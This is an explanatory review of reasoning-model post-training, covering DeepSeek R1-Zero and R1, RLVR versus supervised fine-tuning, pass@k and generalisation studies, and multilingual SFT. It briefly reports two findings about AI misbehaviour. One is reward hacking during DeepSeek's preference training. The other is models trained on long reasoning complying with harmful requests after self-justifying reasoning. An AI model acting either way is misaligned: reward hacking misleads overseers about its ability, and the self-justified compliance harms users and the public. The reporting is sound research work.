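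The SFT model also normally serves as the reference for the KL penalty, so SFT determines which behaviour the penalty preserves. The penalty matters less in RLVR than in RLHF, where it discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. In RLVR, the reward can come from a program that compares two numbers, which is harder to exploit. DeepSeek used only a weak penalty and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out.

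### What R1-Zero learned without SFT

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It put each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The program rewarded correct answers and use of this format, so the template and the format reward partly replaced SFT. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

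On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The starting score helps explain why training could begin without SFT. If a model solved every training problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups of 16 rollouts would include at least one correct answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, but this base model clearly succeeded far more often than once in 1,000 attempts.

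The same approach failed with two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses got longer and more repetitive, but the models made no meaningful progress on AIME. Size may not have been the only obstacle, because another model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-Math-7B, did improve. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's instruction-tuned version.

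Although R1-Zero was trained without SFT, it may still have seen worked solutions during pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B was partly meant to address this problem. That model came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have learned from o1's output.

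R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither fault reduced the model's reward, since the program did not check the content of the reasoning. The model was also poor at following instructions. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey precise requirements such as a maximum number of sentences. Its base model had scored 58.6, and DeepSeek-V3, the same base model with more conventional post-training, scored 86.1. Millions of rollouts on checkable problems had made R1-Zero excellent at mathematics but had not taught it to follow instructions in general, and may have made it worse at this.

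### Why R1 went back to SFT

DeepSeek restored SFT mainly to make the model pleasant to use. It had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated any reasoning that was not in the language of the question. Guo and colleagues describe this "cold-start" set as thousands of examples, while Lambert puts it at more than 100,000 in his textbook. Reinforcement learning had produced most of the reasoning that this SFT stage taught.

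The scores below are from successive stages of the model's development. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

| Version | Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR from the base model | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | SFT on the cold-start set | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
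| Dev2 | Dev1, then RLVR | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then RL with checked answers and reward models | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

The SFT stage produced a model that was 25 points better than R1-Zero at following instructions but 19 points worse on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the AIME loss to the small size of the SFT dataset. RLVR then recovered most of the loss in mathematics and hardly changed instruction following. During this stage DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward prevented language mixing but slightly lowered the coding score. The finished R1 still sometimes reasoned and answered in English when the question was in a language other than English or Chinese.

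Dev3 gives the best evidence of what a model can learn through SFT. DeepSeek trained this version from the base model using only SFT. About 600,000 of the examples were correct reasoning generated after the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Dev3 matched R1-Zero on AIME and was far better at following instructions. Reinforcement learning had been necessary to find these solutions, but a model could then learn from them through SFT.

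The last stage was the only one to use reward models, and it shows why RLVR and RLHF need separate names. Programs still checked the answers for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses scored helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 had judged those pairs, so even this part was not strictly learning from *human* feedback. The stage raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2. Because it combined both kinds of reward, the exact effect of each can't be determined from these figures, but R1 had clearly acquired its mathematical ability before any training on preferences.

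DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to *reward hacking*. In one run, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems.

### Chain-of-thought as something that RL strengthens

Earlier researchers had produced chain-of-thought by prompting for it or by including written reasoning in the SFT data. R1-Zero's template also asked for reasoning, but nobody gave the model examples of good reasoning after pretraining. Its responses still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length around then, which may account for part of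 the change.

GRPO can produce this behaviour without directly rewarding reasoning. If responses that include arithmetic checks are right more often, they get positive advantages more often, and the algorithm makes all their tokens more likely, including those in the checks. Reinforcement learning made useful reasoning more common, and that reasoning produced more right answers. R1-Zero's score therefore can't be credited to chain-of-thought or reinforcement learning alone, since each depended on the other.

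Counting reflective words doesn't prove that the reflection works, though. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained only with SFT also write phrases like "Let me recheck". In earlier experiments it cites, such models corrected a wrong answer only 3% to 5% of the time, however many successful corrections the training data contained.

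Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between how a reasoning model writes a solution and how it decides whether to keep that solution or try again. The SFT loss has a term for every token, so if a solution takes 500 tokens and the decision takes five, about 99% of the terms concern the solution. Reinforcement learning applies the same advantage to the solution and the decision, because both contributed to the final answer. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the solutions.

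This account fits self-correction better than it fits accuracy in general. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another by SFT on the same 800,000 examples as Dev3. The reinforcement learning copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the SFT copy scored 72.6%. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *distillation*. The SFT copy learned from the solutions of a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better method when both have the same information. For a developer with access to such solutions, however, SFT was cheaper and more effective.

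### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them more reliable

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that the base model could already solve most of them occasionally, and that training made it do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called *pass@k*. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected value is

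$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Judged by pass@1, it looks almost incapable of solving the problem, although its pass@100 is nearly perfect.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version within 128 attempts.

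To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after RLVR it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. Its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the model has lost a solution it used to find occasionally. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

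A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

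They concluded that a base model's abilities set the limit for current RLVR. Their evidence that the base model could have written the RLVR model's solutions is thin, because they measured the probability it assigned to those solutions for only two AIME problems. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not apply to much larger models with much more training. DeepSeek's papers don't report how many AIME problems R1-Zero's base model could solve given many attempts, so they can't show whether the conclusion holds for R1-Zero.

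By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every value of $k$ tested. Of the training methods in these experiments, this kind of distillation, which is supervised, most clearly extended what a model could do.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change the result. Generating 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. Researchers have since argued both sides. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) holds that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It cites the opposing view of Liu, Diao and colleagues, who argued in *ProRL* in May 2025 that prolonged training expands that range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues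 that a curriculum, in which the order or difficulty of the problems changes during training, can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Either approach could plausibly work. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost never succeed in a group of eight, so it learns almost nothing from GRPO. If training on easier problems first raises that rate to 1%, about 8% of groups will contain a success, and the model can start learning from the hard problem too. A short training run might end before this happens.

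Suppose the model eventually solves the problem half the time. The base model would have had only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would almost certainly record a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution on very rare occasions. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how often a model must succeed before we say it has an ability.

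The distinction hardly matters to someone who asks a model a single question. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 80% is a large improvement even if the base model would have found the answer somewhere in 100 attempts, because the user usually can't tell which attempt is right.

### How much SFT is best

Work from 2026 suggests that a modest amount of SFT before reinforcement learning is often better than none or a lot. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 training examples between the two methods and tested the models on predicting what proteins do. The F1 scores were as follows.

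| Share of examples for SFT | Familiar inputs | Out-of-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Using all the examples for SFT worked worse than using them all for reinforcement learning. The best share for SFT might be below 20%, since the comparison includes no share between 0% and 20%. It also fixed the number of examples rather than the amount of computation, and each reinforcement learning example takes more computation because the model has to write several rollouts.

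*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that several passes over the data help when SFT is the only post-training, but that a version saved early in SFT can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that long SFT makes a model's answers too alike. GRPO trains a model by comparing its rollouts, so if all eight follow the same method and reach the same result, they provide no training signal.

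Strong SFT can also shorten the reinforcement learning that follows. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model needed only 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT, a tenth of the usual number, when the learning rate was also raised. The two stages together used 45% less computation than one method that mixes supervised examples into reinforcement learning, and 59% less than another. The model did better than both on familiar benchmarks and about equally well on unfamiliar ones.

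The best balance between SFT and reinforcement learning also depends on the base model and the available compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which reinforcement learning begins with a plateau where the reward hardly rises. SFT removes the plateau because it gives feedback on every token. In this model, SFT alone beats reinforcement learning alone when compute is scarce. If the compute for post-training is fixed, better pretraining increases the share that should go to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experience fits this prediction, since its largest base model could start with reinforcement learning, while two much smaller ones made no progress that way.

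## 2025 to 2026: Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to find good solutions and SFT to pass them on to other models, but this doesn't show which method better prepares a model for tasks outside its training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly, and many people now repeat its title as a general rule. In both that paper and the later studies that dispute the rule, the reward came from a program that checked answers, so the debate is about RLVR rather than RLHF.

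### A card game with new rules

Chu and colleagues chose two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, the prompt stated that jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, it stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

Suppose the cards are a queen, a 2, a 3 and a 4. Under the training rule, a queen counts as 10, and one right answer is 10 × 3 − 2 − 4. Under the new rule, a queen counts as 12, so the same steps give 30 instead of 24, and a right answer is now 12 × 2 × (4 − 3). A model that has learned to read the rule and calculate can still succeed, but one that has learned to treat every queen as 10 will fail.

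In the second task, the model navigated city streets by following written directions that mentioned landmarks. It chose its moves from compass directions such as "northeast" during training and from relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The team gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the new rules. Card scores are the percentage of games solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of individual moves that were correct.

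| Task | After initial SFT | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved all four scores and further SFT lowered all four, but most of the difference between the methods comes from the damage SFT did. In the text version of the navigation task, the RL and SFT models ended up 90.5 points apart, and RL's improvement accounts for only 11 of those points. On the card task, the RL model still failed about 85% of the time. These results are strong evidence that narrow SFT can ruin an ability the model already had, but much weaker evidence that RL taught a general skill.

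RL helped more when only the appearance of the task changed. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the RL model's score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, and the SFT model's fell to 11.1%.

The model could also revise an answer after feedback from the checking program, and RL's advantage on the card task depended on this. RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.48 points with one.

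In these experiments, RL worked only after SFT. When the team applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses in which the program couldn't find an answer. RL had worked without SFT for R1-Zero, but R1-Zero started from a far larger base model. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT, and the model kept applying the old rule.

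### Mathematics training and other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training a model on mathematics helps or harms it on other tasks. They tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those tuned with RL kept or improved their other abilities more consistently than those tuned with SFT. Because these models differed in many other ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment.

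They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematical problems. The SFT copy learned from correct solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote in its "thinking" mode. The RL copy was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct final answers. Each score below is an average over four tests.

| Kind of test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
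| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues give RL's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning too, but it worsened performance on the remaining tasks, which include following precise instructions and answering questions in a conversation. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false statements, the base model scored 35.7% and the SFT copy scored 2.3%.

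To compare models, the team divided each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and 20% elsewhere would have a *transferability index* of 40. Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, it can mislead when that gain is small. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT copy described above has an index of −41. Another SFT copy, trained on shorter solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without its thinking mode, has an index of −250, even though it lost less of its ability on these tasks. Its index is worse because it also gained much less in mathematics.

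### Staying close to the original model

A common explanation for RL's advantage is that it changes the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the experiments on forgetting that Lambert describes in his textbook. According to the summary in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the main finding is that SFT makes a model forget more than RL does when it learns a new task, and that the forgetting goes with a larger shift in what the model writes.

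RL tends to cause a smaller shift because it learns from the model's own responses. Suppose the model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. The nearest model that always solves it would keep the right solutions in their original proportions and drop the wrong ones. Its KL divergence from the original would be

$$-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92.$$

Now suppose SFT makes the model always write one teacher solution that the original model would have written once in a million attempts. The divergence is then $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8, although both models are always right. Real training doesn't reach either extreme, but RL moves the model towards the first, and SFT on another model's solutions moves it towards the second.

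Huan and colleagues measured such shifts in their own models. On prompts that test instruction following, the RL copy's divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on shorter solutions. They also asked the models for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. In the RL copy's reply, 14 tokens had a different rank than they would have had in the base model. The reply from the SFT copy trained on thinking had 158 such tokens, including several uses of "Wait", because training on mathematics had taught that copy to deliberate even when writing a simple email.

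Distance from the original model doesn't fully explain the scores, though. The team measured how much the model's internal representations changed on tasks that need little reasoning. RL moved the model 36.9 units and SFT on thinking moved it 38.2, yet their scores were 32 points apart. The SFT copy trained on shorter solutions moved 113.7 units but lost less than the copy trained on thinking.

Lin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding penalties to SFT that kept the model near its starting point. The penalties improved performance under new instructions, but less than changing the training data did, and they sometimes made the model slightly worse at the original task and at harder versions of it. Staying close to the starting point seems to help preserve old abilities but not to be enough for good generalisation.

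### Varied instructions and written reasoning

Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on answers, with the same instructions in every prompt. As in the original study, the models usually did badly when the instructions changed.

To find out why, they built "fake" tests that gave new instructions but marked the answers by the old ones. On the card task, Llama scored 68% on the fake test, nearly as high as its 71% on the familiar task. It could still do the arithmetic but had learned to ignore the rule. This makes sense, because a sentence that never changes during training can't help the model predict the answer.

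The team then varied the rules in the training data, added written reasoning, or did both. The table shows the percentage of card games that Llama solved. The original study tested the rule that face cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
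| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Short SFT, then RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise varied instructions, which solved the problem when the face cards counted as 5. But they barely helped with the original study's rule, which introduces numbers above 10. Written reasoning raised the score on that rule from 0% to 86% without any variation in the rules. In Sokoban with renamed moves, however, varied instructions helped Llama far more than written reasoning alone. The two methods therefore address different difficulties, and a developer would do well to use both.

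This is a good answer to the claim that SFT can only memorise, but it is less convincing as a comparison of SFT with RL. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had first been trained by RL on each task, so RL had already found the solutions that SFT then copied. The RL baseline was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles after RL. On the five-card game, which needs a longer search, RL was still the best method for Llama.

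### How long the training lasts

Most comparisons judge SFT at a single point, usually the end of training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin and colleagues tracked performance throughout SFT and the RL that followed. They found that a model can lose some of its ability to handle unfamiliar inputs during SFT, and that RL can restore it. As Lin and colleagues summarise the explanation, SFT aligns the model's parameters too rigidly with the training task, and RL can turn them in better directions. Some of the apparent progress during RL may therefore be recovery of abilities lost during SFT. The card experiments suggest that this recovery has a limit, since RL couldn't restore a model after too much SFT.

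Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found almost the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematical problems with long written reasoning from Qwen3-32B, a design close to that of Huan and colleagues. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and worsened on several. When they continued to eight passes, performance on many of the other tests first fell, then recovered and exceeded the base model's.

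| Test | Base model | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 54.7 | 72.8 |

The SFT model trained by Huan and colleagues fell to 2.3% on HaluEval, although both teams used the same base model and the same teacher. The two teams' scores for the untuned model also differ by 19 points, so they must have run or marked the test differently. Still, SFT led to a collapse in one study and an 18-point gain in the other, so neither result can be a fixed property of SFT.

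Ren and colleagues noticed that responses became much longer early in training, when the models kept exploring unproductive ideas. Responses shortened again as performance recovered and the models reached right answers in fewer steps. The team thinks models learn the outward form of long reasoning before they learn to use it.

Lin and colleagues had found that performance on new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed during SFT, so longer training hurt in their study and helped in the other. Differences in the training data probably explain this. When the instruction never changes and the target is a bare answer, training rewards the model for ignoring the instruction, and more training strengthens that tendency. Long solutions to thousands of different problems are harder to fit and contain methods the model can use on other tasks.

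The kind of solution used for training mattered a lot. When Ren and colleagues replaced the reasoning with short solutions written by people, some with missing steps, the model's programming score fell to 20.4, well below the base model's. When they trained it on long reasoning about a simple number game, its AIME score rose to 41.7. The game involves little mathematical knowledge, so the model must have gained mainly from practice in trying something, checking it and going back. Smaller models benefited less from the long mathematical solutions, and one with 1.7 billion parameters barely improved or got worse on every test.

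The same training also made models less safe. They complied with harmful requests more often, in many cases after reasoning that the information could serve "educational purposes". Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the same problems without it, and 6.3% in the base model. A habit of looking for ways around obstacles had apparently generalised to refusals, which developers would not want.

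Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of parameter updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The SFT model also learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions, while the GRPO model had to find its own.

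### Equal numbers of rollouts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argued that earlier comparisons had given SFT much less data than RL. In their experiments, GRPO generated eight rollouts for each of about 17,000 mathematical problems, whereas an SFT dataset with the same problems would usually contain one solution to each.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics, including science, planning and everyday knowledge. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they took solutions from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. They started with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 examples in total. They then matched the full number of RL rollouts, about 138,000, of which 98,641 had the wrong final answer.

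| Source of the SFT data | One right solution per problem | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger dataset, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions matched RL. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but that is about the size of the statistical error in the difference, and the team trained each model only once, so it is safer to call this a tie. An experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base was also nearly level, with 42.5 for RL and 42.6 for the best mixture, which was 50/50.

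The result still depended on RL, because the best data came almost entirely from a model that RL had already trained. SFT can pass on skills that generalise well, but in these experiments RL had to discover them first. When SFT used only Qwen3-14B's solutions, it finished 7 points behind, even with 138,000 of them.

The wrong answers may have helped because the reasoning before them was usually right. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade a sample of the wrong rollouts. One judged the steps before the final answer to be right or mostly right in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with right ones barely changed the average (43.4, compared with 43.7).

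The choice of problems also mattered. Performance outside mathematics was better when the team used only the 10,000 or so problems that the model had solved at least once during RL than when it used the larger set of 15,000. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, offers a related explanation. RL learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard, so in effect it selects those of medium difficulty. Developers can filter SFT data in a similar way.

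Hou and colleagues' own explanation is that more rollouts contain more of the rarer solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each solution, such as symmetry arguments or proof by contradiction, and found 138 different methods. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often.

They also proved a version of this for a very simple neural network, trained on questions that each have $K$ right answers, each reached by its own method. Given enough training, RL learns all $K$ methods equally. SFT generalises to a method that makes up at least $1/\log K$ of its examples, but can fail at least half the time on one that makes up $1/K$ or less. With 100 methods, those shares would be about 22% and 1%. The RL result assumes an idealised form of RL. Yue and colleagues found that real RLVR can make a model lose solutions it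 used to find, so the proof probably makes RL look better than it is in practice.

With the computation fixed, training once on all the rollouts also worked better than training several times on part of them. Ren and colleagues had found the opposite, with eight passes over about 2,500 examples beating one pass over 20,000. But their examples were long solutions from a stronger model. These may take several passes to learn, whereas a model can learn more quickly from solutions close to its own style.

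### Scores below chance

One of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro, has questions with ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant, MMLU-Pro+. A model would need to know many of the answers to avoid them so consistently, so the marking program probably couldn't read most of its responses. Hou and colleagues don't explain these scores.

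This could happen in at least two ways. First, the models may have given answers in a format the test didn't recognise. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes models that put the answer in a box or write out the text of an option instead of its letter, and notes that no fixed set of rules can recognise every format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) reports that a model's results on multiple-choice questions vary with the method used to extract its answers. Second, the responses may have been so long that the test cut them off. Hou and colleagues trained for a single pass, and Ren and colleagues found that responses were longest at that stage.

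These scores strongly affect the comparison. The table gives the averages with and without the two tests for models trained on one solution per problem.

| Model | All twelve tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

Without the two tests, the best SFT model is only 0.2 points behind RL, even though it learned from about a ninth as many rollouts. A large part of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from giving answers that a program can read, which matters in any automated system but isn't better reasoning.

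It also weakens the evidence about rare methods. Hou and colleagues counted how often these methods led to right answers on the same two tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. If larger datasets made more responses readable, that count would rise whether or not the methods helped.

Similarly, nearly 90% of RL's own 10-point gain comes from four tests: these two, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard, on which the untuned model scored only 10.9. RL improved the average on the other eight by less than 2 points.

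### Gaining new abilities and keeping old ones

People use "generalises better" to mean either that a method helps a model do something new outside its training data, or that it does less harm to what the model could already do. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure the second, often because they start from instruction-tuned models, which have more existing abilities to lose. Ren and colleagues started from base models partly to avoid this.

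The evidence that RL preserves abilities better than SFT is fairly strong. In the navigation task, SFT destroyed a skill the model started with, and Shenfeld and colleagues found more forgetting after SFT. But SFT doesn't always cause forgetting. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, Hou and colleagues' untuned model scored 77.1, the RL version 76.1, and the SFT version, trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions, 77.5.

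The evidence that RL is better at producing new abilities is weaker. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning improved performance in science and programming, and Hou and colleagues found that SFT equalled RL when the number of rollouts was the same. RL's clearest advantage here is that it can find good solutions when there are none to copy. Forgetting is therefore the main concern for a company adding mathematics to a finished assistant, while a company that starts from a base model and has a good teacher may do just as well with SFT.

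### What this implies for RLHF

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. RLHF also learns from the model's own responses, which seems to limit forgetting, and it usually adds a KL penalty. But this protection is incomplete, since the version of InstructGPT trained with plain RLHF got worse at translation.

If the rules of the card game change, a programmer can update the checker so that it still marks every answer correctly. A reward model, however, has to score unfamiliar responses based on the comparisons it was trained on, and may score them badly. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so success at arithmetic is a poor guide to how well RLHF will generalise to requests for that kind of writing.

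The RLVR studies give some reason to expect that RLHF preserves abilities better than SFT on another model's responses does, but they can't show that RLHF is what enables models to do new tasks. Kirk and colleagues' experiments, in which RLHF scored higher than SFT on every unfamiliar test, are more direct evidence about RLHF.

They also contain very little evidence about languages. Two of Hou and colleagues' twelve tests were in languages other than English. After RL on mathematics, the score on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, rose from 40.1 to 43.6, and the score on an Indonesian test of everyday reasoning fell from 61.7 to 60.8. After SFT on one solution per problem, the Indonesian scores stayed between 59.0 and 61.4, while the Chinese scores ranged from 28.2 to 53.8 across data mixtures, with no clear pattern. These large differences may again reflect the form of the answers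 more than how well the models understood Chinese.

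## 2025 to 2026: When a language needs its own post-training

Whether a model post-trained in English can serve Norwegian speakers depends on what they need from it. If a tenant asks in Norwegian how much of a deposit the landlord can keep, the model's answer can fail in four ways.

| What the model lacks | How the answer fails |
|---|---|
| Task skill | It gets the arithmetic wrong |
| The right reply language | It is correct but in English |
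| Fluency | It is in Norwegian but reads like a translation |
| Cultural fit | It describes another country's tenancy law |

Most studies measure only one or two of these, so English training can look sufficient when a study checks only the arithmetic and far from sufficient when native speakers read the answers.

### Adding one language to English

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, measured task skill in 220 supervised fine-tuning runs. They tuned five base models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, school mathematics and API calling. In API calling, a model turns a request into a command for another program, such as a calculator.

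Each language in a mixture contributed translations of the same examples, about 10,000 for mathematics and 3,000 for API calling. The amount of English data therefore stayed the same when the team added another language. The table shows the median gain over English-only training, in percentage points, after adding one language.

| Language of the test | API calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 |
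| A language in neither training set | 3.38 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 |

Adding Japanese, for instance, would typically help a little in Swahili, but adding Swahili would help much more. Adding a language even improved English scores in 75% of comparisons.

The second language may not explain all of the gain. A bilingual run had twice as many examples as an English one, and the model saw each problem in two forms. The team let every run continue for up to six passes over its data and kept the best version, so the English runs were not simply too short. But they chose that version by its scores in the training languages, which favoured a bilingual model when the test was in its second language. Replacing the second-language examples with reworded English ones would show how much of the gain depends on using another language.

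Training on many languages partly made up for leaving out the tested one. In Spanish and Japanese, the largest models, trained on six or nine other languages, did at least as well as models trained on only English and the tested language. In Bengali and Swahili, training on nine other languages matched direct training in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it. Dhaliwal and colleagues therefore advise developers to collect at least some data in a low-resource language (one with little text available) if it is very different from the other training languages.

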